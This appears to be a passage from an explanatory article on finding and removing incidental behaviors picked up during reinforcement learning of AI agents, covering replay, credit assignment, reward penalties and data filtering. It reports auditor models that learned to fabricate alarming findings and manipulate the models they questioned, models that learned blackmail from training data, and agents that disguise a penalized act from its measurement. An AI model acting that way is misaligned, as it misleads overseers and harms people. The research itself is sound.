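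ΔU(e) = U(run) − U(run without e)

where U measures how well the run achieved its goal. On the panel, the agent still gets food if we delete the touch on E, so the effect of the touch is 0. Deleting the press on C loses the food, so its effect is 1.

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated this for agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulator or shop on a simulated website. The program removes a step, along with any later steps that become impossible without it, and replays the remaining recorded actions. If the task still succeeds, the program labels the removed steps redundant and leaves them out when it tests the next step.

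Leaving out the steps already removed matters because one unnecessary step can make another look necessary. Suppose an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. If the program removes only the return, the run fails, so the return looks necessary. But once the program has removed the trip to the bathroom, the agent is already at the cabinet and doesn't need to return.

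Replay cannot test whether an agent needed a step that only gathers information. An agent might look in a drawer, find it empty and go to the right cabinet next. The recorded run still works without the step of looking in the drawer, but the agent might not have chosen that cabinet if it hadn't looked. Wen and colleagues therefore label every such step necessary, so their method never flags the needless ones.

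*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) changes a step and then lets the agent choose its later actions again, without whatever the original step provided. This takes many reruns because the agent's choices are partly random. Shah also uses Shapley values to handle steps that can substitute for each other. If an agent saves a file twice, deleting either save does no harm, so both look useless, but deleting both loses the file. A Shapley value averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Each save contributes 1 if added first and 0 if added second, so each gets 0.5. In a synthetic test where two of three steps mattered jointly, Shah's estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

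Having a language model read the log and name the step responsible for a failure would take fewer resources, but Shah reports that the best models find the right step only about 14% of the time on one benchmark.

Rerunning also requires restoring the original situation, but an agent can't unsend an email, and a website may change between runs. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) describes two further problems for coding agents. At some points the agent would practically never choose the alternative, and once an agent has condensed its own history, nobody can reconstruct its exact state from what remains.

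Developers can use deletion without suspecting a particular step beforehand. But it works only on acts that appear as separate steps in the log, so it misses a writing style or a wasted movement during a reach. The results also depend on how the developer measures success. For example, a backup looks redundant if the agent turns out not to need it.

### Watching traits during training

Soubki and colleagues recommend measuring unwanted traits throughout training, not just at the end. In their arithmetic experiment, a model that always follows hints that are right 90% of the time gets about 90% of the possible reward, so its reward curve looks normal. Only the separate test with wrong hints exposes the habit. Developers who run such a test on each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) also learn roughly when the habit began and which copies don't have it.

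However, the developer needs a way to score each trait, so they must think of the trait first. Scores based on a model's internal activity can also become unreliable, because training may change how the model represents the trait.

Developers can look for changes they didn't anticipate by comparing a model's internal features before and after training. The method in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) starts by selecting the features whose activity differs most between two models. Developers still have to work out what those features represent. Learning the intended task also changes many features, so a small, harmless habit could easily go unnoticed.

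### Testing parts of the task

If an agent learned a task in stages, the developer can run each stage alone and in new orders. Suppose a kitchen robot has learned to open a drawer, put a cup in it and close it, and always waves its arm after opening the drawer. The developer could ask it to open the drawer and then close it immediately, without putting the cup in. If the robot still waves after opening the drawer, the wave is probably part of the opening skill. If it doesn't, the wave is more likely part of getting ready to put the cup in.

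Such tests can also show whether one skill depends on where another leaves the arm. A failure is hard to interpret, though, because the agent may never have practiced the skills in the new order. And a habit that only the whole task triggers will not appear in tests of the parts.

### Auditors that learned to exaggerate

An automated auditor is a language model that questions another model over many turns to find unwanted behavior. It can follow up on anything strange, so it depends less on a fixed list of traits than the other methods do. But if developers also train the auditor with rewards, it can learn unwanted behaviors of its own.

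Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, describe incidental behaviors that emerged at Anthropic when they trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other models whose instructions contained a hidden behavior. Their first reward depended on how concerning an investigation's results were, and another was a yes-or-no reward. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. The auditor trained on concern pressured other models into confessing, and the one trained on the yes-or-no reward became aggressive and manipulative.

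These rewards were badly designed and directly reinforced exaggeration. Every model investigated in the yes-or-no version also had something to find, so training included no cases where the correct answer was "nothing".

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. In the best version, half of the training used models with nothing hidden, which was necessary to keep false alarms rare. This auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model without this training. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It varied the wording and the scenario and compared the responses, instead of pushing for confessions.

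The trained auditor also did well on models that had learned their hidden behavior through fine-tuning, which is closer to how a real habit arises. But it practiced on behaviors that people had chosen as worth worrying about. An auditor trained this way might well ignore a minor quirk, such as an occasional mention of goblins.

### Correcting the reward

If the reward function directly rewards an act, the obvious fix is to change the reward. On the panel, the agent received 0.2 for touching any lever under the blue light, so a run was worth 1.19 with the touch and 1.10 without it. If the programmer instead gives the 0.2 when the light turns white, a run without the touch is still worth 1.10, but a run with it is worth 0.9 × 1.10 = 0.99. If the agent could turn the light white repeatedly, the programmer would also need potentials or a limit.

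Developers can test a new reward on recorded runs before further training. This is quick, but it only shows how the new reward scores what the old agent did. The new reward could have a loophole that the old agent never used in those runs.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Correcting the reward doesn't help if an incidental behavior became common by luck. The problem then is credit assignment, because GRPO gives every action in a run that happened to succeed the same positive score. A counterfactual method instead estimates how the run would have gone without a given action.

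Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did this for mathematics problems. Their program stops a solution at an intermediate point s, has the model finish it K times, and averages the rewards:

V(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

If a step earns no reward of its own and there is no discount, its advantage is the value just after it minus the value just before it. A touch on E doesn't affect the chance of success, so its advantage is zero on average, even if the original run succeeded. But with nine reruns from each point and a 50% chance of success, the estimated difference will typically be off by about 0.24. Training will therefore still make the touch slightly more or less likely at random, but the touch no longer gets credit for the success of the whole run.

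Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in the model's solutions made little or no difference to its chance of getting the right answer. They also tested PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict this chance. For most of training, that network did little better than random guessing at picking the best of five possible next steps. VinePPO's reruns made each round of training up to five times slower for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and up to twice as slow for one with 7 billion. Even so, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger one.

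Many successors followed. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counts 56 credit-assignment methods for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026. The counterfactual ones compare two expected rewards from the same state:

credit = expected reward after the actual action − expected reward after an alternative

They differ mainly in how they estimate the second term. SPRO (2025) removes a reasoning step and measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls. Its developers report that training was 3.4 times as efficient as with GRPO. C3 and HCAPO (2026) use a language model to predict how the run might have continued, instead of actually rerunning it. TPPO (2026) also avoids reruns, by improving the network that predicts values.

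Zhang warns that developers need to check imagined outcomes against real ones, because they may not be able to tell from a written record even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent touches E only when a hidden switch is on, and every run ends in food. The agent may need the touch when the switch is on, or the touch may do nothing then but would have kept the agent from getting food when the switch was off. The records would be the same in both cases. To find out, the developer has to restore the original state, including the switch, and try both touching E and not touching it.

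Even a real rerun can mislead, because something else may go differently the second time. If an agent succeeds half the time with or without a certain action, a rerun without that action will have a different result half the time. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem with a method called TWICE. A language model can choose each word by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. TWICE saves these random numbers, changes one decision, such as a search query, and reuses the numbers for everything afterward. If the decision didn't matter, the two runs usually end the same way, which makes the decision's estimated credit exactly zero.

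The variance of the estimate shrinks to

(1 − ρ) × variance with fresh random numbers

where ρ measures how closely the results of the two runs go together. It averaged 0.57 in their test, so the variance was 43% of what it would have been. Surio and colleagues also compared the credit from several methods with a much more precise estimate from 128 reruns per decision:

| Method | Text generated, relative to GRPO | Credit with the wrong sign | Correct answers |
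|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 31.8% | 37.4% |
| Reruns with fresh random numbers (CRR) | 1.7 | 21.7% | 40.3% |
| VinePPO | 3.2 | 18.6% | 40.8% |
| TWICE | 1.7 | 6.9% | 42.7% |

The wrong-sign figures leave out decisions that changed the chance of success by less than five percentage points, which would include a harmless extra search. But reusing the random numbers worked best for those decisions (ρ = 0.72), so TWICE should usually give such a search little or no credit of its own.

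TWICE still adds GRPO's score for the whole run to every step, partly because testing every decision is impractical. Some drift therefore remains. TWICE also needs tools that give the same result each time, and Surio and colleagues tested it with at most eight searches per task.

### Charging for extra steps

Perfect credit assignment would keep the touch from being reinforced by chance, but it would not remove a touch that was already common and did not lower the agent's reward. To remove it, the developer has to change the training so that the touch lowers the reward.

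Surio and colleagues tested TWICE on a task that subtracted 0.05 from the score for every search. The agent trained with TWICE made 1.92 searches per question and scored 44.3, while a baseline made 2.41 and scored 34.9. Reruns in which the agent answered earlier had shown which searches were unnecessary. Both agents were trained with the search penalty, so the comparison measures only how much better credit assignment adds to it.

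A flat charge also falls on long runs that need every step. Wen and colleagues charge only for steps that they classify as redundant:

new reward = R − αρ

Here ρ is the fraction of presses in the run that are redundant, not the correlation in TWICE. α sets the size of the penalty. If α is 0.5, pressing A, B, E, C and D earns 1 − 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.9. A run with no redundant presses earns 1, regardless of its length.

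But if every attempt includes a wasted step, training has no clean run to compare them with. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of wasting a step at each of 20 points in a long task. Only about 1% of runs will be clean (0.8²⁰), and only about 9% of groups of eight will contain a clean run. Wen and colleagues create clean runs by deleting the redundant steps from a recorded run. They check that the shorter run still succeeds, then train on it alongside new attempts. Performance fell more when they left out these and other edited runs than when they left out the credit for individual steps.

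With the full method, successful runs averaged 7.9 steps on the household tasks and 5.2 in the shop, compared with 11.3 and 12.6 under GRPO. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state, averaged 8.8 and 5.3, so most of the reduction may not require finding redundant steps.

### When a penalty backfires

A penalty can remove a useful behavior if the behavior's benefit is small or rare. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and checking catches a mistake on one problem in 50, checking adds an average of 0.02 per problem. With a penalty of 0.05 for each check, the agent gets more reward by skipping the check and making the occasional mistake.

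Under GRPO, reducing the penalty for checking doesn't always keep an agent from learning to skip checks. If all eight attempts at an easy problem are correct, their rewards differ only because of the penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so each attempt gets nearly the same score whether the penalty is 0.05 or 0.005. The agent may learn from easy problems to stop checking, then fail to check the hard ones.

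For hitchhiker traits, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a trait score s from the task reward:

new reward = task reward − λs

They have not tested it, and the size of λ can be critical. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and a developer who wants a model to stop following hints subtracts λ from the reward for every answer that agrees with one. If λ is 0.5, a correct answer that agrees with the hint still earns 0.5, more than a wrong answer. If λ is 1.5, the same correct answer earns −0.5, so the model does better by giving a wrong answer whenever the hint is right.

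A penalty can also teach a disguised version of the act. If a style reward adds 0.2 for a metaphor about any creature, and the developer subtracts 0.3 for "goblin" or "gremlin", a goblin metaphor loses 0.1 overall but a troll metaphor still gains 0.2. Training then favors trolls, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. If a sensor on lever E triggers a penalty, an agent whose reward still favors the movement may learn to hover just above the lever, so that the developer's count of touches falls to zero while the wasted movement continues.

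A trait is harder to disguise when developers measure it by changing the situation. For example, Soubki and colleagues' test changes the hints, so a model can't pass it by rewording its reasoning.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI removed the reward that had favored creature words, rather than adding a penalty, and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. Removing a reward doesn't undo what a network has already learned from it, and GPT-5.5's own fine-tuning examples also contained many mentions of goblins.

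OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they started testing the model in Codex. OpenAI then added an instruction against it to the developer prompt, which the model receives before the user's request. This was quick and needed no retraining, but it only suppressed the habit. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the habit back.

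The decline in GPT-5.4 followed the retirement of the Nerdy personality, so it provides little evidence of whether the other repairs worked. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a later model trained with the corrected reward and the filtered data.

### Why deleting examples often fails

In June 2026, Engels and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind listed seven possible reasons why filtering fine-tuning data works so poorly. For example, the filter may miss mild instances of a trait, or the remaining data may still suggest the kind of character that would have that trait. The filtered data may also no longer cover some situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.

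A trait may also pass through data that seems unrelated to it. In 2025, Anthropic prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those sequences developed a much stronger preference for owls. Filtering the sequences for references to owls would have removed nothing. But this effect depends on the two models having the same starting point, and Google DeepMind's teacher and student models had different ones, so it probably doesn't explain the traits in Gemini.

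The team's most useful comparison involved the prompts that mattered most for Gemini's doubts about the date and for blackmail. They changed the responses to those prompts, which made up 5–7% of the total, and trained the model again each time:

| Responses to the key prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Does the model have the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| From Gemini | From OLMo's teacher models | Yes |
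| From OLMo's teacher models | From Gemini | No |
| None, because the team deleted the prompts | From Gemini | Yes |

A plausible explanation is that a replacement example shows the model what to do in that situation. After a deletion, the model can only generalize from the remaining examples, which also came from Gemini.

The blackmail result calls for some caution because OLMo hardly ever notices the opportunity for blackmail and might not be capable enough to take it. But Gemini trained on the responses from OLMo's teachers noticed the opportunity almost as often as the other versions did, and seldom took it when it noticed. Blackmail also increased when the team used Gemini's responses for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, those in which one of the models had refused a request.

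Changing the teacher does not always remove an incidental behavior. It hardly affected Gemini's negative emotion, and the students' scores tended to rise and fall with their teachers', so a new teacher may introduce other unwanted behaviors.

### How far the comparison with animals goes

Most of these methods have a counterpart in animal training:

| Method for agents | Closest method for animals | Where the match fails |
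|---|---|---|
| Compare rewards with and without the act | Log what the animal did before each reward | A trainer can't rescore old sessions under a new rule |
| Delete a step and rerun | Cover lever E and start from the same light | The animal remembers its earlier runs |
| Track a trait at every checkpoint | Film and count the act in each session | A trainer can't go back to last week's animal |
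| Run subtasks alone or in new orders | Start the chain at one link | The test itself teaches the animal something |
| Use an automated auditor | Have an outsider run a blind test | Reward may have taught the auditor to exaggerate |
| Charge for extra steps | Use a timeout or restart the chain | A timeout is unpleasant and changes what the animal sees |
| Estimate counterfactual credit | Click at exactly the right moment | A click also strengthens the acts just before it |
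| Delete examples of the act | Stop rewarding the act | Extinction gives the animal new experience, while deletion gives the model none |
| Replace examples with better ones | Reward clean repetitions | The animal has to produce the clean version itself |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | Keep the dog behind a gate when guests arrive | The gate makes jumping on guests impossible, while a model can ignore its instructions |

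The biggest difference from training an animal is that a developer can copy an agent, switch off its learning and run it a thousand times from the same saved state. If the agent gets food just as often without touching E, the touch was unnecessary from that state. An animal trainer can cover E and watch the rat, but the rat learns from the test, and the trainer can't return it to its earlier state.

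A developer can also calculate exactly what each run would have earned under another reward rule, because a programmed reward is a number. How much a dog trainer's treat strengthened a paw raise depended on the dog's hunger, its past rewards and what it had just done, so even with a perfect video of the session, she can only estimate the effect. She also has to correct the habit in the dog she has now.
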